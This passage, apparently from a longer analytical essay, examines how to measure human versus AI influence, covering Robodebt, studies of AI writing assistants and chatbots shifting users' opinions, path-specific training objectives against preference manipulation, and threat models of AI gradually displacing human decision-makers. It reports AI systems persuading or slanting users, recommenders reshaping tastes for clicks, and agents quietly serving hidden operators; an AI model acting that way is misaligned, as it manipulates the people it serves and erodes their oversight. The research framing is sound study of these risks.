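Robodebt, often cited against automation, is consistent with the argument that software can execute an instruction exactly, but it shows that the instruction must first be translated correctly into a formula. Parliament required income to be assessed by the fortnight, and the formula averaged it over longer periods. The software applied the formula exactly, so it departed from the statute. The officials who had asked employers for payslips had followed the statute more closely. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet the next year left this out.

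A statute is translated into a formula once, usually out of public view, and an error in the translation affects everyone, as it would if a single AI model represented a whole town. When many officials apply a law, lawyers and journalists can notice differences between their decisions. A change to the software can also correct an error for everyone at once, as it did when the government abandoned averaging, but only after someone with power over the formula decides to change it. Until then, hundreds of thousands of people had no official who could settle their case by looking at a payslip.

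Automation can therefore replace one kind of public influence with another, making outcomes respond more fully to those who write the rules and less to the people the rules apply to. It serves the legislature only if the formula matches the law. A legislature could check this by attaching worked examples to a statute, with the correct answer for each, and requiring the agency to run its software on them before launch. A single example of someone who worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half would have exposed Robodebt's error before the first letter went out.

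## AI assistants that change the preferences they serve

In the cases so far, people knew what they wanted before an AI system passed it on or applied it. Many people now also use AI while making up their minds. A resident might ask an assistant whether the town should spend more on buses, then have it write her comment to the council. The comment may state her opinion accurately, but the assistant may have helped her form it.

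### Earlier and later preferences

A causal graph of this case needs two preferences. Let P₁ be what the resident wants before she uses the assistant, and P₂ what she wants afterwards. A is what the assistant tells her or suggests, and Y is the outcome. There are five arrows:

- P₁ → P₂, because people keep many of their opinions
- P₁ → A, because the assistant responds to what she writes
- A → P₂, because its answers may change her mind
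- P₂ → Y, because she acts on her later preference
- A → Y, because the assistant may also write or do something for her

To measure the AI's own influence, the analyst now has to specify which preferences to hold fixed. Holding P₂ fixed leaves only the effect along the arrow from A to Y, while holding P₁ fixed also includes the assistant's effect on what the resident wants. An analyst who first measures the resident's opinion after she has used the assistant can't estimate that additional effect.

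### Ten converts in a vote of 100

Suppose 100 people vote on the bus plan, which needs 51 votes to pass. They all discuss it with the same assistant, which argues for the plan and persuades ten opponents to support it. Nobody else changes sides.

| Initial supporters | Result without the assistant | Final supporters with the assistant | Result with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | fails | 50 | fails |
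| 41 | fails | 51 | passes |
| 50 | fails | 60 | passes |
| 51 | passes | 61 | passes |

The plan still passes if and only if at least 51 people support it when they vote. But it now needs only 41 initial supporters instead of 51. If between 41 and 50 people support the plan at first, the assistant decides the result.

A measure that counts any path through a human as human influence would attribute the whole result to humans, because the assistant affects it only through people who cast their own votes. Comparing votes with final opinions wouldn't reveal the assistant's influence either, because they agree perfectly. Giving each voter an AI representative that states their view accurately wouldn't help, because it would state the converts' new view. To find the assistant's influence, researchers have to record opinions before people use it and compare the result with what would have happened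 without the assistant.

In this example, one more initial supporter still means one more vote for the plan. That changes if the assistant converts a fixed share of opponents. If it converts a quarter of them, the plan needs only 35 initial supporters, because 35 + 65/4 is just over 51. One more initial supporter then adds only 0.75 votes on average, since a quarter of opponents would have voted for the plan anyway. The assistant has made the plan easier to pass and the result less responsive to what people originally thought.

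### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An early experiment on whether assistants can change opinions in this way used one that only completed people's sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned about a third to write alone, a third to use an assistant that favoured social media, and a third to use one that opposed it. Both assistants were GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue for one side. They suggested a continuation whenever the writer paused, which the writer could accept word by word or ignore.

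Other people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. That is ten more people in every 100, as in the voting example, although some of them may otherwise have been undecided rather than opposed.

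The assistant shifted the posts by about 0.5 standard deviations and the opinions people gave in the survey by about 0.2. Some of the effect on the posts probably went directly from A to Y in the graph, without a change of opinion. Someone who used the posts to gauge opinion would therefore overestimate how far it had moved.

Jakesch and colleagues checked whether people had accepted suggestions just to finish sooner. Posts written in less than 160 seconds shifted more, but posts that took four to six minutes also shifted. The researchers asked about people's earlier opinions only after the task, because answering beforehand might have made people feel committed to those opinions. By then the assistant had also affected what people said they had thought before. Random assignment still makes the average effect on P₂ reliable, but we can't tell from the data which individuals changed their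 minds.

Most participants were unaware of the slant. Even when the assistant contradicted their own view, only 30% said that its suggestions weren't balanced.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), a larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, found the same pattern in two experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for people convicted of felonies. Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and further than when people read similar suggestions as static text. According to Particle.news' summary, *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale and occurred even when people didn't accept the suggested text. The shift therefore doesn't seem to depend on copying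 the suggestions, although people who reject suggestions may differ from those who accept them.

The researchers also warned some participants about the bias, either before or after they wrote. Naaman told Scientific American that "nothing helped". If so, labeling an assistant as biased wouldn't restore the threshold of 51 in the voting example.

Being able to edit an assistant's text protects P₂ from misstatement only if people do edit, and it doesn't protect P₂ from the influence of the suggestions themselves. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British writers received AI-written paragraphs on political questions and were told to edit them until the text reflected their own opinions. They made changes only 23% of the time, though some paragraphs may have needed none. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) combined 19 interviews with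 records of 1,291 writing sessions and found that judging the assistant's suggestions replaced some of the writers' own thinking. These writers felt in full control because they could always change the text.

### Persuasion in conversation

An assistant that completes sentences has little room to argue, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that openly tried to change people's minds. The paper is a June preprint that the team later extended. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

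The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. For a second study, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
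|---|---|---|
| randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| laypeople selected through a tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. Some people change sides between surveys without anyone persuading them, so the 48% isn't the AI's causal effect. The 16.5 percentage point difference from human persuaders is a better guide to what the AI added.

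The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to replies of human length and speed. Without the limit, its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The limit also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12, and persuaders who made more claims on average were also more persuasive. The limit's effect is causal because the researchers set the limit, but the evidence that claims are the mediator is weaker because they didn't randomise the number of claims separately from length and speed.

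The AI could also affect what people did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. On average, those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same policies five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. If the ten converts in the voting example reverted at the same rate, only one or two would remain after several months, and the plan would again need about 50 initial supporters. The result therefore depends heavily on the date of the vote, and a plan that passes may stay in force after the converts have reverted. People who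 talk to assistants every week may have less time to revert, but the experiments didn't test repeated persuasion.

The participants had also agreed to take part and were paid. A campaign would find it harder to get 14 minutes of an uninterested voter's attention.

### 1.5 million conversations

Experiments show what an assistant can do when researchers instruct it to take a side. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use instead. They had language models read and rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025.

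They looked for three ways a conversation could separate people from their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could distort her beliefs by convincing her that the forest is worthless scrub, her value judgement by pressuring her to rank economic needs above the environment, or her action by writing a public comment that doesn't express her position. In the graph, distorted beliefs and value judgements affect P₂, while the distorted comment affects Y directly.

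The study mainly measures the *potential* for distortion. For example, a conversation gets the severe rating for beliefs if the assistant confirms a delusion or invents information, whether or not the user believes it. About 0.076% of conversations got this rating, and severe ratings for value judgements and actions were rarer. The rates depended strongly on the topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development.

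With events this rare, small errors in the ratings matter. If the rating model wrongly rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues checked the model against human ratings and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's on a four-level scale. That is accurate enough to find patterns but not to establish an exact rate, and they warn against reading the figures as precise.

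The researchers also searched for signs that distortion had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they had acted in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent a message the assistant wrote and then regretted it. The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never return to tell the assistant.

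None of these figures is a causal effect. In the most common pattern for beliefs, users looked for confirmation, got it and built on it. Someone who already suspects that their neighbours are spying on them may both ask an assistant about it and become more convinced over time, with or without the assistant's help. P₁ then affects both A and P₂, and a transcript can't show what the person would have believed otherwise. Sharma and colleagues suggest randomised trials for future work. A trial could assign some users an assistant that questions such suspicions and others the usual assistant, then compare their beliefs some weeks later.

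### Training an AI not to use people's preferences

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who trained an assistant to get users' approval could therefore encourage such conversations unintentionally. Similarly, a recommendation system can raise its score by making people's tastes more predictable.

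Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a formal remedy in which the designer names a part of the world, such as users' preferences, that the AI must not use as a means to its goal, and trains the AI only on effects that bypass that part. They call a part *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, because few people would want a company to decide which beliefs its software should promote.

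Let Z be the delicate state, a an action the AI could take, and ā a default action that the designer considers harmless. R is the reward. Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises

E[R(a, Z(a))],

so the AI also gets credit for changes in Z that raise its reward. A *path-specific objective* maximises

E[R(a, Z(ā))]

instead. The action can affect the reward by every other route, but the delicate state takes the value it would have had under the default. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, this is the natural direct effect with Z as the mediator.

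The AI may still change Z, but it has no reward incentive to do so, because such a change doesn't affect its training score.

### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues explain the method with an example in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking a long path earns a reward of 1. A short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which clears the short path but earns no reward itself.

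An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects a reward of 10. The designers then treat the person's position as delicate and calculate every reward as if the person were still on the path. The short path now earns nothing even after a push, so the agent takes the long one and collects 1. Here the designers could have penalised pushing instead, but that requires knowing which changes to penalise, which is much harder with opinions.

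The agent can still respond to changes that it didn't plan. If it sometimes acts at random and accidentally pushes the person into the river, it makes its next decision with the person already there, and it takes the short path. This flexibility lets an AI serve people's new preferences when they change their minds for unrelated reasons. But the method gives the agent no reason to pull the person out. Under this objective, an assistant that accidentally misled a user would have no reason to correct her opinion, and it could benefit from the mistake afterwards.

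### The recommender

The same calculation applies to preferences. In a hypothetical example, a user clicks on science articles 60% of the time and on angry political articles 50% of the time. After one round of political articles, she clicks on them 90% of the time. Over two rounds, the expected number of clicks is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 for politics and 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for science, so ordinary training leads the recommender to show politics. If the calculation instead fixes her preferences at their starting values, the expected number for politics falls to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, and the recommender chooses science.

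Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they saw, and users who clicked became more likely to return. The researchers treated users' preferences, but not their loyalty, as delicate because they considered it fair to win loyalty with good recommendations. Every so often, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful ones, which rewarded recommenders that had made their users more predictable.

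They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed under the default. One kept preferences at their starting values, one simulated them under random recommendations, and one assumed that each user slowly came to like their favourite topic more. Using any of the three slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy or any noticeable change in loyalty.

Preferences still drifted. Even random recommendations changed them somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed people more of the same topic. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, *stability*, which means that the delicate state is unlikely to be harmed unless something deliberately tries to change it. Without stability, the hypothetical user's interest in politics could rise even if the recommender wasn't trying to change it. If she had clicked on political articles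 65% of the time at the start, the fixed-preference score would be 1.3 for politics and 1.2 for science. The recommender would then choose politics because she already liked it, and her interest would still rise to 90%.

When effects unfold over several steps, a recanting witness arises, as in the sepsis simulation, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions to identify the path-specific effect. A poor estimate of Z(ā) can still remove the AI's incentive to change the user's preferences, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the AI does. But the AI may then serve preferences that the user no longer has.

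### What later evidence adds

Farquhar and colleagues suggested that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and hear from many sides. The later experiments on writing assistants give some reason to doubt this, because GPT-3's slanted suggestions changed people's minds even though it received no reward for doing so. A path-specific objective wouldn't prevent this if a model had learned a slant from its training text. But the researchers had deliberately made the assistant's slant strong, and in the persuasion study the AI's effect faded, which suggests that opinions are more stable over months than over an afternoon.

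Sharma and colleagues tested whether the incentive exists in current training. Developers often train assistants with a *preference model*, which predicts which reply people would prefer out of several. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select the best. This selection had little effect on how often the replies took over the user's judgement. The preference model therefore didn't reward such replies as strongly as users' own ratings would suggest, but it didn't penalise them either.

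They recommend preference models that directly take people's empowerment into account. This would penalise accidental harm as well, which a path-specific objective doesn't. It also requires someone to specify what an empowering reply looks like, and Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to avoid that kind of specification.

### Informing and manipulating

People also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose a resident opposes the bus plan because she thinks it will cost her $400 a year, and an assistant correctly tells her it will cost $40. If she then supports the plan, her change of mind follows the same causal arrows as one caused by manipulation. A path-specific objective that protects all her opinions would remove the assistant's incentive to help her by changing her mind. It could still reward the assistant for accurate answers, but not for any benefit that depends on her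 changing her vote.

The graph alone doesn't show whether the ten converts in the voting example were informed or manipulated. That requires more information, starting with whether the assistant's claims were true. Someone other than the user has to check those claims, because in the persuasion study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones.

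An assistant can also mislead with true statements, for example by listing every benefit of the buses and none of the costs. It helps to know whether the assistant would have argued the other way if the facts had been different. In the experiment about social media, the assistant took a randomly assigned side and moved people in both directions on the same question. Those shifts can't all have been responses to better evidence about social media, even if individual suggestions were accurate.

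Another possible test is whether people still approve of their change of mind once they know how it happened. Regret can reveal a problem, as it did for some users who had sent messages written by Claude. But most of the users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, so approval doesn't prove that the assistant informed them.

Researchers could also measure factual beliefs separately from values, by asking the resident what she thinks the buses will cost and how much she cares about public transport. A designer could then treat only her values as delicate and reward the assistant for making her factual beliefs more accurate. This works best for questions with known answers. Many political claims, such as "social media is good for society", mix facts and values too closely to separate them.

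An experiment on the bus plan vote could compare voters who have no assistant, voters whose assistant presents the main facts and arguments on both sides, and voters whose assistant argues for the plan. Suppose that nobody changes sides without an assistant, the balanced assistant converts six opponents in every 100 voters, and the partisan one converts ten. To win, the plan would need 51 initial supporters in every 100 voters with no assistant, 45 with the balanced one and 41 with the partisan one. The fall from 51 to 45 would show the effect of balanced information, and the further fall to 41 the added effect of one-sided advocacy. These figures depend on what the researchers consider balanced, so they would need to publish the balanced assistant's instructions and transcripts for supporters and opponents of the plan to check.

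## Should influence through AI count as human influence?

A mediation analysis can show that most of the residents' influence on a budget passed through an AI system, but not whether that influence still belongs to the residents. That depends on what makes influence someone's own, a question that lawyers, political theorists and AI researchers have answered differently.

The *responsiveness view* counts any route as human influence if it reliably responds to what the person wants. The *participation view* also requires humans to be among those who decide. The *conditional view* counts AI-routed influence as human influence if the AI meets certain conditions, such as the person being able to inspect and replace it.

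### Any route that responds

People already act through machines and still get credit for what they do. A man who can't speak may use a device that predicts whole sentences from a few eye movements. If the sentences follow what he wants to say, it would be strange to claim that he has no say in family decisions because software produces his words. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defines disempowerment as a loss of causal influence by humans or by values they endorse. Under this definition, disempowerment depends on causal influence, regardless of who makes the final decision.

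The law seems to treat influence through AI as human influence. Under agency law, a deal that an agent makes within their authority binds the principal as if the principal had made it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American law that courts often follow, says that a computer program can't be an agent and treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the user is bound in much the same way.

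American legislators dealt with software agents long before language models existed. Their main text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. One of its rules, enacted in the West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction* section, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no individual reviewed the agents' actions or the resulting terms.

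In 2024, the United Nations commission on trade law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to enact (UNCITRAL, 2025). Article 7 lets the parties to a contract agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't agreed, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. The drafters avoided calling AI systems "autonomous" because the word might imply that the systems have an independent will.

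Under rules like these, the deals Claude made for Anthropic's employees in Project Deal would count as the employees' own, including one agent's purchase of a snowboard for a man who already owned the same one.

The snowboard also shows why legal attribution doesn't measure influence. To measure the man's influence, we have to ask what the agent would have bought if he had wanted something else. Attribution under Article 7 doesn't depend on the answer, so an agent that bought things at random would bind its owner just as firmly as one that followed his wishes. The parties can also settle attribution in advance by contract, but a contract can't determine how strongly the agent responds to its owner. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* is part of a joint project with UNCITRAL to draft terms for settling attribution.

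Attribution rules let people rely on deals with a stranger's software. Suppose a buyer asks an AI agent for 100 chairs and it orders 10,000. Under article 8 of the Model Law, the seller can't rely on the order if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. The outcome depends partly on what the seller knew, which is separate from how far the order reflected the buyer's wishes. Liability also needs further rules, because the Model Law leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other law. UNCITRAL's guide acknowledges that tracing an AI system's output to the will of a particular party can be difficult, but courts can apply article 7 without doing so.

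Contract law also fits some of the earlier cases better than others. A delegate's owner is its user, so contract law attributes the delegate's deals to the owner. Someone who gets a bill from a welfare agency's software is not its user, and neither are the voters who elected the government, so the analogy gives no reason to attribute an automated administrator's decisions to the public.

Without support from the law, the responsiveness view can still rely on the example of the speech device. But a company could meet the view's conditions and still get its own way. Its assistant could persuade residents to oppose a new tax on data centres, and its delegates could then vote exactly as the residents wished. A delegate might also follow its owner for years until the company changed the delegate's instructions.

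A defender can reply that such a delegate was never reliable, because a reliable route must keep responding to the owner's new wishes after a software update and when those wishes would cost the company money. This is a good reply, but it makes the view much harder to apply. Nobody can test a model that the company hasn't built yet, and the company's past conduct is weak evidence of what it will do when it has more to gain. So judging whether the software is reliable also requires judging whoever controls it.

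### Humans among those who decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, by Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of the policy institute RAND, describes control in terms of *decisive coalitions*, an idea from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. It is *minimal* if removing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose three measures: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

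A hypothetical planning board has five seats and decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Human seats | AI seats | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
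| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The minimal coalitions have three members in every row, but their composition changes a great deal. Giving one seat to an AI reduces the number of all-human minimal coalitions from ten to four. Once AI systems hold three seats, they can pass anything on their own, and humans need at least one AI vote to pass anything.

Moon and Boudreaux call this *AI enfranchisement*, one of three ways they think AI can erode human agency. Another is *disenfranchisement*, where fewer humans take part. If two members of the all-human board left without being replaced, two people could form a majority instead of three. The third is *agenda control*, where an AI system shapes which options reach the people who decide. If software screens ten planning proposals and passes on two, the five human members still cast all the votes, but they can't adopt the other eight,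 even unanimously.

In RAND's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people don't know about options they never see. A record of who voted would not show it. To detect it, an analyst would have to treat the screening software as a participant that no coalition can overrule when it rejects a proposal.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, and nobody outside it can ever affect a result. Its members could be AI systems or people, such as three generals, so the end state is a loss of agency to AI only if the coalition includes AI systems. Boudreaux argues that people might not recover from such a state because AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be expensive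 and complicated. He and Moon suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government and the military.

But if AI systems would decide as people wish, it isn't obvious why people need to be in the coalition. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) offer a historical reason in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions have served people partly because they needed people's participation. Governments needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies needed workers and customers. People influence institutions explicitly, for example by voting or boycotting a product, and implicitly, because an institution that treats people badly enough loses the labour and cooperation it depends on.

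Kulveit and colleagues give the *rentier state* as an example of weaker dependence. It lives largely on income such as oil revenue, so it needs its citizens' taxes less and can more easily ignore them. They expect that governments could come to resemble rentier states if AI systems produced most of the wealth and staffed the administration and the police. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and an official can interpret a harsh rule leniently. AI systems that did these jobs exactly as instructed would remove those checks, so making each system obedient would not solve the problem.

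Causal mediation analysis would have trouble detecting the influence workers have because they might refuse to work. If a government drops a planned tax because it expects a strike, no strike occurs, and a researcher who records only votes and strikes finds no effect through workers' refusal. The effect may also appear only when a government considers something very unpopular. A study of an ordinary change of preference, such as a wish for more buses, could therefore estimate the effect as near zero even if workers still had this influence and were about to lose it.

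Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that worsens the loss of influence. He argues that they leave out conflict and collective agency, although people who see a technology as a threat usually interpret what is happening, organise and push back. Robodebt partly supports both sides. Complaints, tribunal rulings and court cases eventually stopped the scheme, as Jedlička would expect. But people acted through tribunals and courts with human members, the kind of participation Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. They also expect that AI surveillance and policing could make protest less effective. Whether people react faster than they lose the means to do so is an empirical question.

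Sitting in a decisive coalition also doesn't guarantee any influence. The official in the permit office who copies every AI proposal can veto each permit but adds nothing to the decision. Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override an AI's recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. These figures would help identify an official whose approval is a formality.

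Officials who do use their own judgement raise a harder problem, because they may pass on less of the public's influence than a machine would. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by a second person usually breaks the causal chain between a first person's act and a later harm. In one of their examples, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. He caused the forest fire if an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, but if someone else deliberately pours petrol on the flames as they die out, that person caused it.

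On this account, an official with discretion resembles the person with the petrol, and a machine that applies fixed instructions resembles the breeze. A faithful machine may therefore preserve more of a person's influence than a human intermediary does. A resident whose wish reached the budget through faithful software could say that she brought about the spending, while one who persuaded a councillor could say only that the councillor chose to agree with her.

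This comparison has limits. Hart and Honoré wanted to explain how lawyers and ordinary speakers pick out *the* cause of a harm, and they treated giving someone a reason to act as a separate kind of connection. In causal mediation analysis, a councillor's free choice doesn't break the causal chain. If she would have voted differently under the old preference, the preference had an effect through her. The people who run AI systems can also act freely. If an operator secretly changes a delegate's instructions, the result is the operator's doing on Hart and Honoré's account, because the change is a deliberate act by another person.

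A defender of the participation view can also deny that discretion is a defect. Hanna Pitkin argued in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that a representative must act in the interests of the people represented and respond to them, while exercising independent judgement. In her view, someone who only carries out orders is a tool, and someone who is persistently at odds with constituents without a good explanation has stopped representing them. A councillor who rejects a popular bus plan because it would bankrupt the town may therefore represent residents well, even though their wish for buses did not affect her vote.

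Pitkin's account distinguishes between two roles people might want an intermediary to play, transmitting their wishes and judging on their behalf, but it doesn't show that only a human can judge. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic analysis of AI agents in markets, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect that such agents will have to learn when to act on their own and when to defer to their principals. An AI could also give an explanation for departing from instructions, but unlike a councillor, it can't lose a seat if residents find the explanation poor.

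Kulveit and colleagues also see a role for AI intermediaries. Their proposed remedies include AI delegates that would advocate for people's interests with high fidelity and keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out. They list as an open research question how to distinguish AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence. Someone who accepts their whole argument therefore still needs to know which delegates would help.

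### When a delegate's influence is its owner's

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* makes the related demand that AI-mediated decisions in public life stay under identifiable human authority and be transparent enough for people to contest.

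Together, these ideas and the problems above give four conditions for counting influence through an AI as human influence. The AI must be faithful to its principal's preference. It must not have produced that preference. The principal must be able to inspect what the AI does and revoke its authority. The AI must also be independent of the company that built it or the platform it runs on. Each condition is a matter of degree that researchers could measure.

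To measure fidelity, researchers can use the test described for group decisions, which compares the effect of a person's change of mind with and without the AI. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a preference can be lost either because the principal fails to state it fully or because the agent misreads what the principal stated. They expect both problems to matter more for complicated preferences. For example, someone selling a house mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things.

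Comparing three results would separate the loss due to an agent's misreading from the loss due to a brief instruction. Suppose that a house buyer comes to care more about a short commute. This change would shorten her commute by 12 minutes if she searched carefully herself, by ten if an agent searched after interviewing her at length, and by six if the agent had only her usual one-line instruction. If the interview captured everything she wanted, the agent's misreading accounts for two of the lost minutes and her brief instruction for the other four. A better model might recover the two minutes, but recovering the other four requires asking her better questions.

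Researchers can measure the condition on where preferences come from without deciding which preferences are authentic, even though parents, friends and newspapers also shape what people want. They can adapt the experiments on writing assistants by randomly assigning people to use one company's assistant, another's, or none. If support for a policy is then eight points higher among users of one assistant than among users of another, the choice of company caused that gap.

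Researchers need a better measure of inspection than the override rate. If an owner overrides 3% of a delegate's decisions, the delegate may be excellent or the owner may not be looking. To tell which, researchers could insert 100 known mistakes among the decisions the owner reviews, then count how many the owner catches and how many correct decisions the owner wrongly reverses. An owner who catches 90 of the mistakes has real control over the delegate, while one who catches 10 is mostly trusting it.

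An agency should test whether it can revoke its AI system's role in practice, for example by switching the system off for a random sample of cases and measuring how long staff take to decide them, how many errors they make, and whether their decisions follow current policy. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping people with the necessary expertise. The right to switch off the AI is of little use if no one can do the work without it. For a personal delegate, the equivalent measure is the time and money it takes to move to a competitor, including any spent teaching a new agent everything the old one knew.

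Independence is the condition owners are least able to check. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, describe "shadow principals", such as model providers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. They worry that users will believe they alone control the agent and so won't try to protect themselves. If agents do the browsing, advertisers may stop paying websites for human attention and spend the money on influencing AI systems instead.

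To measure independence, researchers could keep the owner's wishes constant and change the operator's interests. Let Y(p, o) be the outcome when the owner's preference is p and the operator's interest is o, with 0 for the old value and 1 for the new one. The ratio

(E[Y(0, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)]) / (E[Y(1, 0)] − E[Y(0, 0)])

compares the operator's effect with the owner's. For example, suppose an agent recommends one brand of shoes 40 percentage points more often when its owner starts to prefer durable shoes to cheap ones. If a hidden sales commission raises recommendations of that brand by ten points, the ratio is 0.25. The numerator is a form of the AI's own influence, and a company would have to cooperate with auditors or face a legal duty to let them test it.

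A small ratio for each user can still add up to a lot of power if one company runs everyone's agent. Suppose a provider's update changes 5% of the votes its delegates cast in a town of 1,000 voters. That is 50 votes if the provider runs every delegate, but five if it is one of ten equal providers and the only one to make the change. Shahidi and colleagues think that if successful agent companies turn out to need their own foundation models (the large general-purpose models that agents run on), the market for agents will probably become as concentrated as the market for those models already is.

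The philosopher Seth Lazar explains why this matters even if no company misuses its position. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, he argues that algorithmic intermediaries such as digital platforms shape the relations between the people they connect, so whoever controls them has power over those people. For that power to be justified, the controller must use it for good ends, use it in the right way, and have the right to hold it. A commission test can show that an operator hasn't biased its delegates, but it can't show that anyone authorised the operator to decide whether to bias them.

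One might object that human representatives would fail this test too, an objection that also arises for AI representatives in group decisions. Councillors depend on parties and donors, and residents may wait years for a chance to remove them. The test also has no obvious pass mark. If a delegate's position moves three quarters as far as its owner's when the owner changes their mind, and the delegate takes a week to replace, a yes-or-no answer about whether its influence is human would be arbitrary.

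It is better to apply the same tests to AI systems and humans than to rule on whether influence through AI counts as human influence. A town might find that its AI system follows residents' wishes more closely than the council does but is harder to replace, which is more useful to know than whether either passes. The results should also show who is represented well, because an average can hide large differences. Stocker and Lehr expect people with more technical skill and money to build or customise agents that serve them well, while less sophisticated users remain more exposed to shadow principals.

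Testing people individually can also overstate how free they are to stop using their AI delegates. Each person may be able to switch theirs off in a minute, but if every seller and employer bargains through a capable agent, anyone without one will get worse deals. A measure of how hard it is to revoke a delegate therefore has to include the disadvantage of managing without an AI while everyone else has one.

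### Two towns with the same total effect

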